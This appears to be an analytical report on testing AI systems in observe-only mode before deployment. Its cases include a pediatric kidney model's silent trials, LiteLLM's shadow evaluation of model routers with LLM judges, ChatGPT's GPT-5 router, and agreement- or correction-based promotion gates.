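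Visible output can also make a good model look bad. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development, including one that examined this problem. Suppose a model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, the doctors act on the warning, and the patient recovers. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the records. A help desk would have the same problem with a router that flags a likely outage early enough for engineers to prevent it.

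### The first silent trial

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by poor drainage of urine. Many cases clear up without treatment, while others involve an obstruction that needs surgery. To tell them apart, doctors at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years. They may also order a scan that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle and a catheter. The researchers hoped that a model could use early ultrasounds to identify the children who would need surgery and spare some of the others these tests.

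The model takes two images of a kidney and returns a probability of obstruction. Its developers had 1,643 kidney observations from 294 patients, counting repeat ultrasounds separately, and tested it on a random fifth of them. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

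The researchers also needed a cut-off above which the model would flag a kidney as obstructed. Missing an obstructed kidney could do serious harm, so they aimed for a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that the model would flag 90% of obstructed kidneys. On the test images, its sensitivity was 92%. Its specificity, the share of unobstructed kidneys it left unflagged, was 69%.

The first silent trial ran from August to December 2020 and produced 523 kidney observations from 150 patients. The clinical team treated the children as usual, and a separate research team recorded the model's predictions and later collected the decisions about surgery. The model had flagged every kidney, and its AUC was 0.50.

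The model had probably given nearly every image the same score. Kwong and colleagues report an AUC uncertainty range of 0.50 to 0.50, whereas random scores on 523 images would have produced a range several points wide.

Because the model flagged everything, its sensitivity was 100%. A gate whose only condition was at least 90% sensitivity would have promoted a model that could not distinguish between kidneys. Similarly, a router that sent every ticket to the security team would never miss a security incident. A gate that limits missed cases therefore also needs to limit false alarms.

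### Finding the fault

Kwong and colleagues suspected three differences between the old data and the new. The children in the silent trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61. The share of obstructed kidneys that were on the right side had risen from 36% to 42%. The original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, only some of which had been processed.

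The researchers first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which barely helped. They then ran the new images through the original preparation steps. This did not solve the problem, but saving the results as JPEGs and reloading them did.

| Version, tested on the first silent trial's data | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
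| Age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Images re-saved as JPEGs | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Images re-saved, age and side added | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |

The paper's abstract lists age, side and image format together as the problems that the trial uncovered. The patients had changed, but the table indicates that the format caused almost all of the failure. Someone who stopped at the first plausible difference would have started collecting ultrasounds of younger infants as new training data. That could have taken months, whereas fixing the format required an extra step when preparing the files.

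No test on the original dataset could have revealed the fault, because the fifth of the images held out for testing came from the same collection as the training images. A ticket router trained on plain-text exports could fail in the same way if live tickets contained many formatting codes.

Most drops are smaller than this. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for connecting models to electronic medical records, reports on 12 models that predicted laboratory results. When the models ran silently on live data, their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past records. One possible reason is that some data in the hospital's research database was not yet available when the live model made its prediction. The researchers therefore recommend basing the final decision to deploy on the silent trial's figures.

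A drop of a few points is also harder to diagnose than a collapse. If the new file format had affected only one of the clinic's ultrasound machines, the hydronephrosis model's average performance might have dropped slightly, and the researchers could easily have blamed that on the patients being younger.

### Testing the repair on new data

After the failed trial, Kwong and colleagues retrained the model on the original data plus the data from that trial, then ran a second silent trial with 711 kidney observations from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91 when the model received the patient's age and the kidney's side along with the images, and 0.92 with images alone, so the added information was unnecessary. The image-only version had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 52%.

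Of the two results after the repair, 0.85 and 0.91, only the 0.91 comes from an independent test, although the abstract describes them as coming from two independent silent trial datasets. The researchers found the repair by trying changes on the first trial's data and seeing which one raised the score. The jump from 0.50 to 0.85 is far too large to be luck, so it confirms that they had found the fault, but 0.85 is a poor estimate of how well the model would do on other children.

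Suppose an operator has ten versions of a router that would each be right on 70% of tickets in the long run. The operator scores them all on the same 100 tickets and keeps the best. If their mistakes are unrelated, the winner will typically score about 77%, although it is no better than the other nine. On another 100 tickets, it would probably score about 70%.

Retraining makes the problem worse. Once the first trial's images and outcomes were in the training data, the model could have scored well on them by memorising the answers, so a good result would not have shown that it worked on new patients. A strict retest would also exclude any child from the first trial, because children with hydronephrosis return for repeat scans. Similarly, if developers use tickets from observe-only mode to correct a router's mistakes, they need different tickets to test whether the corrections worked.

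The second trial's figures suggest that the model could help doctors decide which children can skip invasive tests, but not which children need surgery. The trial included 75 observations of obstructed kidneys and 636 of unobstructed ones. At the reported rates, the image-only version would flag about 74 of the obstructed kidneys, along with about 305 that did not need surgery. Only one flag in five would be right, which is too few to justify sending a child to a surgeon. But among the roughly 330 kidneys left unflagged, only about one would be obstructed.

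The reported ranges for these figures are too narrow because the 75 observations came from only 28 children, and Kwong and colleagues treated repeat ultrasounds of the same kidney as independent. They also checked the version with age and side by sex, affected side, ultrasound machine and postal code, and found sensitivity above 90% in every group that included an obstructed kidney. The 100% sensitivity reported for children with swelling in both kidneys is based on a single obstructed kidney. They also report that specificity was above 50% in every group, but their table shows 48% for children with swelling on the left.

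A kidney counted as obstructed if the child had surgery, so the model was judged against a human decision. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on families' preferences, surgeons' judgement and changing guidelines. If surgeons operated on a kidney that would have recovered without surgery, the model would have been marked wrong for not flagging it.

### A leak in the blinding

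The doctors' decisions can serve as the right answers only if the doctors are blinded to the model, and at SickKids the blinding was incomplete. Mandy Rickard, the nurse practitioner who leads the hydronephrosis clinic, also oversaw the model and co-wrote the silent trial paper. During the silent phase, she found that she could anticipate how the model would classify an ultrasound. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports that the share of children she sent for invasive scans fell from 80% to 58% over three years.

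Her colleagues attribute the change to her repeated exposure to the model and call the effect induced belief revision. They say nothing else about her practice changed, but that is hard to establish from one person's record over three years, during which her patients or skill could also have changed. Fewer invasive scans may well have been good for the children, but the change was a problem for the trial because a clinician who has learned from the model will tend to agree with it.

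The hospital's team suggests limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the care. On a help desk, the operator should, if possible, choose someone who is not also assigning tickets to review the router's log, even though the dispatcher who knows the most about the teams is the obvious choice.

### How other silent trials work

*STEP* cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. El Arab and colleagues describe silent evaluation as variable and not yet standardised. They cite a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers used different terms, reported their trials differently, and had no formal guidance.

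Individual trials give some idea of the range of practice, though a count of trials doesn't show how long they typically ran or how often researchers set pass criteria in advance. The first hydronephrosis trial lasted five months. Besides measuring accuracy, Kwong and colleagues found that an untrained user needed less than a minute to get a prediction. They also asked 44 patients and families about the use of AI in their care, and about two thirds supported it. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay ran silently for six months and 1,052 admissions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how the researchers stored its predictions and compared them with the actual stays, month by month.

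Some researchers also use the silent period to adjust the system. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British team used the results to help choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents. This is sensible, but a team that changes the settings afterwards needs new cases to test them, as Kwong and colleagues did after their repair.

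Researchers may set a numerical target in advance without making it a pass mark. Before launching a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within 60 days, clinicians decided that three out of four of its high-risk predictions should be right. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life* explains that the developers used this figure, with past data, to set the alert threshold. The model then ran silently while they assessed the first results and fixed technical problems. Kwong and colleagues used their 90% sensitivity target in a similar way and stated no pass mark for the silent trial. An AUC of 0.50 was clearly a failure even without one, but a result of 0.80 would have been open to dispute. Either team could have made its target a gate condition by requiring the model to reach it again on the silent trial's data.

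### What clinicians do once they can see it

A silent trial can't show how clinicians respond to a model's output, because they never see it. Once the model is in use, they might ignore correct warnings or follow wrong ones. Either response would change the model's effect on patients, but the accuracy measured in the trial wouldn't reflect it.

SickKids has planned a study of this for the hydronephrosis model. A copy of the trial's registration (Syfrah, 2026) lists a target of 322 children up to two years old and a planned start in August 2026. A clinician will first write a plan for each child without the model, choosing between discharge, further ultrasounds, invasive tests and referral for surgery. The clinician will then see the model's prediction and may revise the plan. The main measure is how often clinicians revise their plans. The researchers will also compare the plans with an expert's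 decisions and check whether less experienced clinicians change their minds more often.

The expert will make the final decision about each child's care without knowing whether the prediction changed the clinician's plan. This keeps the untested model from influencing the children's care, but it also means the study can't show whether using the model makes them healthier. *AI as an intervention* recommends randomised trials to answer that question, with cheaper and safer silent trials first.

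This gap is smaller for a ticket router that acts alone, because no dispatcher has to decide whether to trust it. It matters more in trial mode, where the person reviewing every assignment may accept wrong ones as readily as the radiologists accepted wrong ratings.

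## Routers that choose between language models

A router that chooses between language models is unusually easy to test in observe-only mode, because a company can send the same question to two models and read both answers.

The main purpose of a model router is to save money. Providers charge much more for their strongest models than for their small ones, and many requests don't need the strongest. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Auto Routing* describes one such router. LiteLLM is a gateway, software that passes requests from a company's applications to language model providers. An application sends every request to a single name, such as "smart-router", and the router sorts it into one of four tiers: simple, medium, complex or reasoning. The operator chooses a model for each tier. In one sample configuration, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 handles the two lower tiers, Claude Sonnet 5 handles complex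 requests, and the flagship, Claude Opus 5, handles reasoning.

By default, the router sorts requests with a simple scoring formula based on seven features of each request, such as its length and whether it contains programming terms or phrases like "step by step". This takes less than a millisecond. The operator can also have a small language model do the sorting, which adds a charge to each request.

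Either method can go wrong. If an assistant presents a complicated plan and the user approves it with "yes", a router that reads only the user's messages may rate that reply as simple and send the work to the cheapest model. LiteLLM lets the sorting model read the assistant's replies too, but that option is off by default, partly because turning it on changes what existing customers spend.

### How LiteLLM's shadow evaluation works

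LiteLLM released a feature called shadow evaluation on 22 August 2026. Suppose the online shop's support assistant runs entirely on Opus 5, and a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes. Opus 5 answers her as usual. The operator has chosen to sample 10% of requests, and if hers is in the sample, the gateway sends a copy through the router. The router classifies the request as simple, and Haiku writes a second answer that nobody receives.

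According to LiteLLM's *v1.98.0*, the release notes for the first version, the copy runs as a separate task, so it doesn't add to the customer's wait. The gateway samples only requests that the current model answered successfully, and skips those whose contents the operator has chosen to keep out of the logs. The evaluation therefore provides no evidence about requests the current model failed to complete, and perhaps little about the most sensitive ones.

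Another language model, the judge, then compares the two answers and either picks the better one or calls a tie. It receives them in random order, labeled only A and B. According to Lo's launch post, *Shadow Evaluations*, the operator gets the share of wins, ties and losses at the end, overall and for each tier, along with the judge's average confidence and the cost of judging.

At launch, an evaluation stopped after a set number of judged turns (a turn is one request and its answer), 200 by default and 2,000 at most. According to LiteLLM's *Auto Router Feature History*, version 1.99, released ten days later, replaced this limit with a dollar budget. The current documentation, LiteLLM's *Evaluate on Your Traffic*, gives a default budget of $10 and a maximum of $10,000, covering both the duplicate answers and the judging. An evaluation also has a time limit, seven days by default and 30 at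 most. A busy support desk could spend $10 in one morning and never sample a weekend, so the operator should choose a sampling rate low enough to spread the budget over the whole period.

The first version could sample requests from only one key, the credential an application uses to reach the gateway. Operators can now also sample requests from a team or a user, and compare up to four router configurations in one evaluation. Lo explains in *Auto-Router* that every configuration receives the same requests, so one can't look worse merely because it received harder ones.

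Running both models also gives a better estimate of savings. Once a router is live, the operator has to estimate what the expensive model would have cost on requests it never answered. LiteLLM's savings report assumes the expensive model's answers would have been as long as the actual ones, but models differ a lot in how many tokens (short pieces of text) they use. Providers charge by the token, usually including the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. In LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark*, a middle-priced Gemini model used 981,308 reasoning tokens on 300 prompts, while the flagship used 581,883.

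### What the 88.1% figure means

LiteLLM tried the evaluation on its own traffic and reported that the router matched or beat the current model on 88.1% of 143 judged turns. LiteLLM's *Public Benchmarks* gives the percentages behind this figure, from which the counts follow:

| Judge's verdict | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Router's answer was better | 14 | 9.8% |
| Tie | 112 | 78.3% |
| Current model's answer was better | 17 | 11.9% |

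The 88.1% is the sum of the first two rows. By the same count, the current model matched or beat the router on 90.2% of turns. Both figures are high because they include the ties.

Lo argues that a router should aim for ties, because it mostly picks a cheaper model and a tie then means the same quality for less money. That is a good reason not to require a router to win, but it makes the 17 losses the most important number in the table, and 17 is too few to estimate the loss rate precisely. If each turn were an independent draw, the 95% interval for the true share of requests that get a worse answer would run from about 8% to 18%.

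The real uncertainty is probably larger, because turns from the same conversation resemble each other and one long session on an awkward subject could produce several of the losses.

In its separate benchmark, LiteLLM counts a tie as half a win, so 50% means the two sides are equally good. On that scale, the router scored 49% in the shadow evaluation, with an interval of about 45% to 53%, so the judge found no clear difference in average quality. This is a fairer summary than 88.1%, and it is still a good result for a cheaper system. But some people still received worse answers, and an operator would want to know how bad those answers were.

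Most comparisons can end in ties for several reasons. Any competent model can explain a return policy if the policy is in the prompt, so many pairs of answers are equally good. The judge may also miss a difference. The router may also pick the model that the application already uses, in which case the judge compares two answers from the same model. Only the first reason suggests that the cheaper model is good enough.

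LiteLLM also breaks the results down by tier, and Lo suggests using this to find a weak tier and replace its model. Finding a weak tier takes far more than 143 turns. In a four-month production deployment that LiteLLM describes, 95% of requests never reached the flagship tier. At that rate, about seven of the 143 turns would have reached it. One loss in those seven would be a loss rate of 14%, with a confidence interval from about 3% to 51%. A gate therefore needs a minimum number of cases in each tier as well as overall.

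The tiers are also the router's own labels. If it misclassifies a hard question as easy, the poor answer counts as a loss in the simple tier. Giving that tier a stronger model would fix the answer, but the shop would then pay more for every easy question because of a sorting error. Someone has to read the losing answers to tell whether the router missorted the question or the model was too weak for an easy one.

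A larger sample would have been cheap. The judging cost $1.55, about a cent per turn, so ten times as many turns would have cost about $16 to judge, plus the price of the duplicate answers.

### When the judge is wrong

LiteLLM's benchmark gives some idea of how reliable these judges are. The company ran 300 prompts through three Gemini models and had a model from another provider compare the answers. Each comparison was run twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. The judge's two decisions conflicted on 32% of pairs, which LiteLLM recorded as ties. On questions whose answers a program could check, the judge's decisions agreed with the program 90% of the time.

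A shadow evaluation makes only about one judge call per turn, so it can't catch such contradictions. Randomizing the order of the answers keeps a preference for the first answer from favouring either side overall, but the preference still produces meaningless wins and losses. Suppose both sets of answers in LiteLLM's evaluation were equally good, and the judge picked an arbitrary winner on a fifth of the turns. That would give about 14 wins and 14 losses, close to the actual 14 and 17. A router that really gives worse answers to 12% of requests and better ones to 10% could produce the same result.

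These possibilities have different consequences for the shop, and the operator can read the 17 losing answers to see which is closer to the truth. Judging every pair in both orders would also help, but it would roughly double the cost of judging.

Missed mistakes are a more serious problem because they don't cancel out. When the judge overlooks an error in the cheap model's answer, it may record a loss as a tie, which counts in the router's favour. This is most likely when a wrong answer looks right. In LiteLLM's benchmark, for example, the judge read the models' code, but nobody ran it.

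The launch post gives Claude Sonnet 5 as the default judge, and the sample configuration also uses it for the complex tier. An operator who keeps both settings will have the model judging some of its own answers. A judge from another provider, like the one LiteLLM used in its benchmark, would be safer.

A tie can also mean that both answers were bad. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days and both models tell the customer she has 60, the judge may reasonably call them equal. LiteLLM has since added optional grades to address this. The operator writes a rubric of up to 4,000 characters, and the judge grades each answer from 1 (fails the criteria) to 5 (fully meets them). The grades distinguish a tie between two fives from a tie between two ones, and an answer can win with a 2 against a 1.

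LiteLLM reports how often each combination of grades occurred, so an operator can count the turns on which the current model earned a 5 and the router's model a 2. This count is a better measure of harm than the number of losses. The feature is off by default. Every part of the gateway that shares the database has to support it before an operator turns it on, because older parts may record verdicts without grades, which LiteLLM leaves out of the grade distribution.

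But the same judge gives the grades, so it may give both return-policy answers a 5 if it has no information about the real policy. According to LiteLLM, the grades are estimates and don't guarantee correctness. Writing the 30-day limit into the rubric would let the judge catch a wrong answer, but the operator has to think of including it beforehand.

### Is the cheap model enough on its own?

A router could match the current model only because the cheap model handles almost everything well. In that case, the shop could send every request to the cheap model and do without a router.

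LiteLLM tested this in its benchmark with a shuffled control, which sent each model the same number of prompts as the router did but chose the prompts at random. A router that sorts well should beat this control. A tuned version of the rule-based router scored 41.5% against the flagship, while the control scored 39.2%. The difference was 2.3 points, with an interval of −0.2 to 4.8, so the sorting may not have helped.

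Sending every prompt to the cheapest model scored 43.7%, higher than the router, and cost $0.25 instead of $3.89. The router had sent most prompts to the middle model, which cost 14 times as much as the cheapest one and gave worse answers. The router's complexity score was barely better than chance at predicting when the cheapest model would fall short, with an AUC of 0.52 on the training prompts. Programming terms show that a request is about code, but not whether a small model can handle it.

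Another LiteLLM router, which compared each prompt with labelled examples, did better. It scored 46.8% at about the same cost, clearly above the control. The benchmark results show that a router can save a lot of money while making nearly arbitrary choices. They don't show that LiteLLM's current routers are poor, because the benchmark covers only three models from one family and the rule-based score is now one of several sorting methods that LiteLLM offers.

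A shadow evaluation that compares one router with the current model would miss this. Operators can now test several configurations on the same requests, so they could add one that uses the cheap model in every tier. If that configuration loses no more often than the real router, they don't need the router.

### Conversations and tool use

Duplicating a request works best when the request is a single question. In a conversation, the copy includes all the earlier turns, with the current model's replies. If Opus 5 is the current model and Haiku is the candidate, Haiku always answers just one turn of a conversation that Opus 5 has kept on track. A small mistake by Haiku doesn't affect later turns, because the next copy contains Opus 5's reply instead. After promotion, Haiku would have to continue from its own mistakes.

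Tools make this worse. When an agent asks to search a folder or run a test, the application normally carries out the request. But the application never receives the shadow answer, so the step that the router's model asked for is never carried out. Operators have been able to include such turns since version 1.101, but the judge can only compare the two proposed steps. If one model proposes running the tests and the other proposes editing a file, the judge has to guess which would have worked. The experiment with coding agents described earlier found that switching models early in a task can quickly make the old record useless.

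Agents also distort the sample. Lo notes that most requests in an agent's session are tool results, follow-ups and retries, not new questions. An agent might send 40 requests while working on one user question. If the gateway samples requests at random, long sessions make up most of the sample. They include many routine steps on which any two models would do the same thing, which is another likely source of ties.

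Some safeguards also depend on how the models chosen by the router have behaved so far. For example, LiteLLM's router can move a request up a tier when an agent keeps repeating tool calls or errors. In a shadow evaluation, those repetitions come from the current model, so the operator doesn't learn whether the safeguard would help when a cheap model repeats itself.

Changing models during a session can cause outright errors too, for example when a gateway passes one model's reasoning to another that can't accept it. LiteLLM can avoid this by keeping a session on the model that handled the first turn. But a session that opens with an easy question may then stay on the cheap model when the questions get harder.

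For work with many steps, it is better to test whole tasks, because the results include the effects of accumulated mistakes, which a shadow evaluation leaves out. LiteLLM gave its router and Opus 5 the same 21 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work on a computer's command line. Each solved 16, and the router cost 27% less. However, 21 tasks are too few to rule out a sizeable difference, and they may not resemble a company's own work. The operator of a support desk could give the router a random selection of whole conversations in a limited release, and compare their outcomes with those of the rest.

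### The reverse test and the missing pass mark

After adopting a router, an operator can reverse the evaluation. Users receive answers from the models the router picks, and the gateway sends copies of some requests to a fixed baseline, such as Opus 5. Comparing the answers shows whether the router still performs well as requests and models change. This usually costs more per turn than the evaluation before adoption because every copy goes to an expensive model.

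The reverse test works better for conversations in one respect, because the history now contains the earlier answers of the router's own models. But the baseline model starts from the same history. If Haiku misunderstood the customer three turns ago, both new answers may be worse, and the judge may call a tie even though Opus 5 would have handled the conversation well from the beginning.

LiteLLM reports all these results but sets no pass mark. Lo is too quick to treat 88.1% as enough to settle the question of quality, because the decision also depends on what was wrong with the 17 losing answers. The shop should probably switch if they were merely wordier, but not if three of them gave customers the wrong refund terms.

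LiteLLM was stricter in its benchmark. It applied two conditions to the router that uses labelled examples: a win rate of at least 45% against the flagship, counting ties as half, and savings of at least 50%. The router had to meet both with 95% confidence, and it failed at both of the settings tested:

| Setting | Savings | Win rate | 95% interval for win rate | Failed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
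| More requests to the flagship | 47.5% | 48.2% | 45.8–50.5% | Savings |
| Fewer requests to the flagship | 58.2% | 46.8% | 44.0–49.5% | Win rate |

The second setting would have passed if LiteLLM had ignored the interval around the 46.8%. The 143 turns from the shadow evaluation would barely meet the quality condition under LiteLLM's rule, with a lower limit of about 45.1%, and only if the turns were independent.

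Other companies build the gate into the product. Akka's *How do you know a smaller model is good enough to promote?* describes a design with a threshold for each class of work. The smaller model has to match the current model's quality score while using fewer tokens, and it takes over only the classes in which it passes. Akka also requires the test to cover the range of cases in a class, because a thousand nearly identical requests effectively test only one case.

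Akka's *What happens when a promoted model degrades later?* extends the design to demotion. Grading continues after promotion, and if the score for a class falls, the router sends that class back to the previous model, so the operator has to keep that model available. These pages describe a sensible design, but they don't show how well it works, because Akka publishes no results for promotion or demotion.

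### ChatGPT's router

The best-known model router reached the public in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT. GPT-5 was a group of models, and a router chose between a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder problems. According to the GPT-5 system card, the router considers the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the request needs tools, and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". People who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of the models.

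OpenAI continuously trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and how often answers are correct. A company can measure correctness on test questions before launch, but it can collect data on switching only once the router's decisions take effect, because users have to see a model's answers before they can switch away from it. Training also keeps changing the router, so results for one month's version may not hold for the next month's.

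Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of worse performance after GPT-5 launched and that many people blamed the router. The complaints are weak evidence of how well the router sorted requests, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The older models disappeared from consumers' accounts as soon as GPT-5 arrived (Willison, 2025). People who disliked the new system could not return to the old one, and some of them simply missed GPT-4o.

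OpenAI reversed part of this within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, and by 12 August it was available again to all paying users. He also promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired it. If OpenAI had followed Akka's rule about keeping the previous model available, it would not have needed this reversal.

OpenAI's description of the training signals doesn't include the standard the router had to meet before launch. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* lists the router's architecture among the details the company kept private. OpenAI may still have tested the router thoroughly despite the poor launch, since a router can pass a test of answer quality and still annoy its users.

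Four months later, OpenAI withdrew automatic switching for most users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a release note of 11 December 2025 announcing its removal for people on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest subscription. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose a reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing *WIRED*, puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

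Cost was one likely reason, as Gizmodo's headline suggests, because reasoning models use more computing power. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a brief secondhand summary, gives another. The router had raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1% to 7%, but it had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, apparently because people preferred a quick answer to a better one. The evidence is thin, since the summary doesn't explain how OpenAI separated the router's effect from other changes during those four months.

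If the account is right, the router could easily have passed a shadow evaluation like LiteLLM's. The judge compares finished answers without considering how long they took, so it would probably have preferred many of the slower ones. An operator can record waiting times in observe-only mode and make them a gate condition. But to find out whether people will accept the wait, the operator has to apply the router's choices to some users' requests and compare how often those users return with how often everyone else does.

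## Agreement with people as the test of readiness

A company that wants to automate work its staff already do can compare the system's choices with theirs. Two published proposals use this comparison as a promotion gate. One is based on how often the system and a person independently choose the same thing, and the other on how often a reviewer corrects the system. Both take little extra work, because people are making these judgements anyway. But people make mistakes, and they sometimes approve things without really looking.

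### The AI Autonomy Coefficient

Some companies sell a service as AI while people do most of the work behind the scenes. To expose this, Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, propose measuring the share of decisions that the AI makes alone:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{decisions made by the AI alone}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

They consider any product with an α below 0.5 to be human labour presented as AI and suggest a target such as 0.8 for deployment.

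A new system has to reach the target twice. In an offline test, α is the share of test cases on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. In the shadow phase, the system and a person both decide every task, and the person cannot see the system's choice. Every disagreement marks the task as one that needs a human:

$$\alpha_{\text{shadow}} = \frac{\text{all tasks} - \text{tasks with a disagreement}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

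If a router and a dispatcher choose the same team for 75 of 100 tickets, α is 0.75. If the target is 0.8, the router fails, and its developers have to re-engineer it and start again from the offline test. If α drops below the target after deployment, the developers retrain the system, but the procedure has no step in which the operator takes back authority in the meantime.

The symbol α therefore stands for the model's confidence in the offline test, its agreement with people in the shadow phase, and the absence of human involvement after deployment. None of these measures accuracy. A model that is confident about everything gets an offline α of 1, and an operator can raise α after deployment simply by asking people to decide fewer cases. The paper's formula for total cost includes computing, review and human work, but not the cost of wrong decisions.

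Mairittha and colleagues report one case study, of an unnamed product. The old version had an α of 0.38, and people's time accounted for over 90% of the cost of its decisions. The first version of its successor scored 0.45, and the gate blocked it. After three rounds of re-engineering, the successor scored 0.85 and passed. The paper doesn't describe the task or give the number of decisions, the length of the shadow phase, or how often the released system was right. So the case study is evidence that developers can raise agreement when release depends on it, but it provides little evidence about whether the released system was good.

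### When the system is right and the person is wrong

The procedure would record the double-charge ticket as one that needs a human, even though the dispatcher sent it to a team that couldn't fix the fault.

Suppose the operator later works out the right team for all 100 tickets in the shadow phase:

| Choices | Tickets | Router right | Dispatcher right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same team, and it was right | 68 | 68 | 68 |
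| Same team, and it was wrong | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Different teams, router right | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Different teams, dispatcher right | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Different teams, neither right | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 83 | 75 |

The router is more accurate than the dispatcher, but it fails the test. Its developers then retrain it on the dispatcher's choices, and it learns to copy the dispatcher on the 15 tickets where the dispatcher was wrong. α is now 0.90 and the router passes, but it is right on only 68 tickets.

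A router that makes no mistakes will agree with a dispatcher only when the dispatcher is right. Ericsson's manual process was 75–78% accurate, so such a router would have missed an agreement target of 0.8 there.

If a system and people agree on a fraction α of tasks, their accuracy can differ by at most 1 − α, because only the tasks where they disagree can create a gap. If a system agrees with people on 85% of tasks and the people are right on 75%, the system's accuracy is between 60% and 90%. This range rules out a disastrous system but doesn't show whether promotion would make the work better or worse.

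In real disagreements, the AI is often right. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People working alone disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. Only the AI was right in 21% of all cases, and only the person was right in 13%. Marking every disagreement as "needs a human" would therefore have been a mistake about three times in five.

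Agreement also didn't guarantee that the AI was right. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases overall, so the person must have made the same mistake in about 10%, and all of those would count as successes under α. These proportions depend on the tasks and on how good the AI is, so they would probably be different at a help desk.

### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) uses corrections instead of blind agreement. Its framework gives an agent authority separately for each skill. The agent begins in an observe-only tier, where it learns from records of people's work and produces no outputs. After a set number of sessions, a person can authorise it to move up, and the agent doesn't have to meet any measured condition.

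This is a weaker form of observe-only mode than the shadow phase above, because the agent makes no decisions for anyone to judge. That does little harm, since the next tier is a sandbox where a supervisor reviews every draft. In the tier after that, the agent prepares outputs for real use and a person approves each one. In the last tier, the agent works alone and people handle exceptions.

Promotions after the observe-only tier do depend on evidence. The operator divides the agent's outputs for a skill into consecutive windows of $N$ outputs and calculates the correction rate of each window $W$:

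$$\rho(W) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x \in W} c(x)$$

Here $c(x)$ is 1 if output $x$ needed a human correction and 0 if it did not. After window $W_t$, promotion requires all of the following:

- $\rho(W_t) < \rho(W_{t-3})$: the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- $\rho(W_t) \le \tau_{\text{corr}}$: the correction rate is no higher than a fixed limit.
- $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x \in W_t} \mathbf{1}[Q(x) \ge \tau] \ge p$: at least a share $p$ of the outputs reach an acceptable quality score $\tau$. This applies only if the operator has a validated way to score quality, $Q$.
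- $H_{\text{auth}} = 1$: a person has authorised the promotion.

Demotion is automatic and needs no one's approval. It happens if the correction rate rises above a separate limit, or if the agent's inputs become too different from its earlier inputs. To regain its authority, the agent has to meet every condition again and get a new authorisation. Requiring a person's approval only for promotion makes sense because delaying a promotion usually does less harm than leaving a failing agent in charge.

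The first condition is flawed because it requires the correction rate to fall. An agent with no corrections in either window can't qualify, since its rate can't go below zero. With a limit of 10%, an agent whose rate falls from 12% to 8% can be promoted, but an agent that has never needed correcting stays under supervision until its rate rises and then falls.

The condition is also easy to meet by luck. If an agent never improves and needs correction on an average of 5% of outputs, its correction rate over a window of 50 outputs will be lower than it was three windows earlier about 41% of the time. The operator can check again after each window, so the agent will probably pass before long. It would be better to require that the correction rate has not clearly risen, and to rely mainly on the fixed limit.

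Weber and Taneja's small pilot tested a different part of the framework, the software that generates several answers and selects or combines them. A Qwen model answered 40 to 60 prompts per arm, and a Gemma model graded the answers on six qualities, such as whether they gave a realistic next step. The average score was 0.717 when the system only retrieved passages from a professional's material, and 0.957 after the researchers turned that material into structured guidance. On prompts about a new topic, the score fell to 0.930, and combining several candidate answers brought it back to 0.957.

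The researchers took these scores before any person had checked the answers. They report no correction rates, promotions or demotions from the pilot, so it can't show whether the promotion rule works. The rule needs at least four windows, and even 60 prompts would leave only 15 outputs in each.

### Why a correction rate falls

A low correction rate can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Weber and Taneja say so themselves. The arithmetic is simple. Ignoring corrections that weren't needed, the correction rate is the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the reviewer catches:

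| | Agent's error rate | Errors caught | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First window | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Three windows later | 20% | 40% | 8% |

The agent is no better than before, but with a limit of 10% it now meets both conditions on corrections. A reviewer who gradually loses interest produces the pattern that the gate requires, and also makes demotion less likely, because demotion partly depends on the same rate. Weber and Taneja want operators to monitor how engaged reviewers are, but their promotion formula has no condition for engagement.

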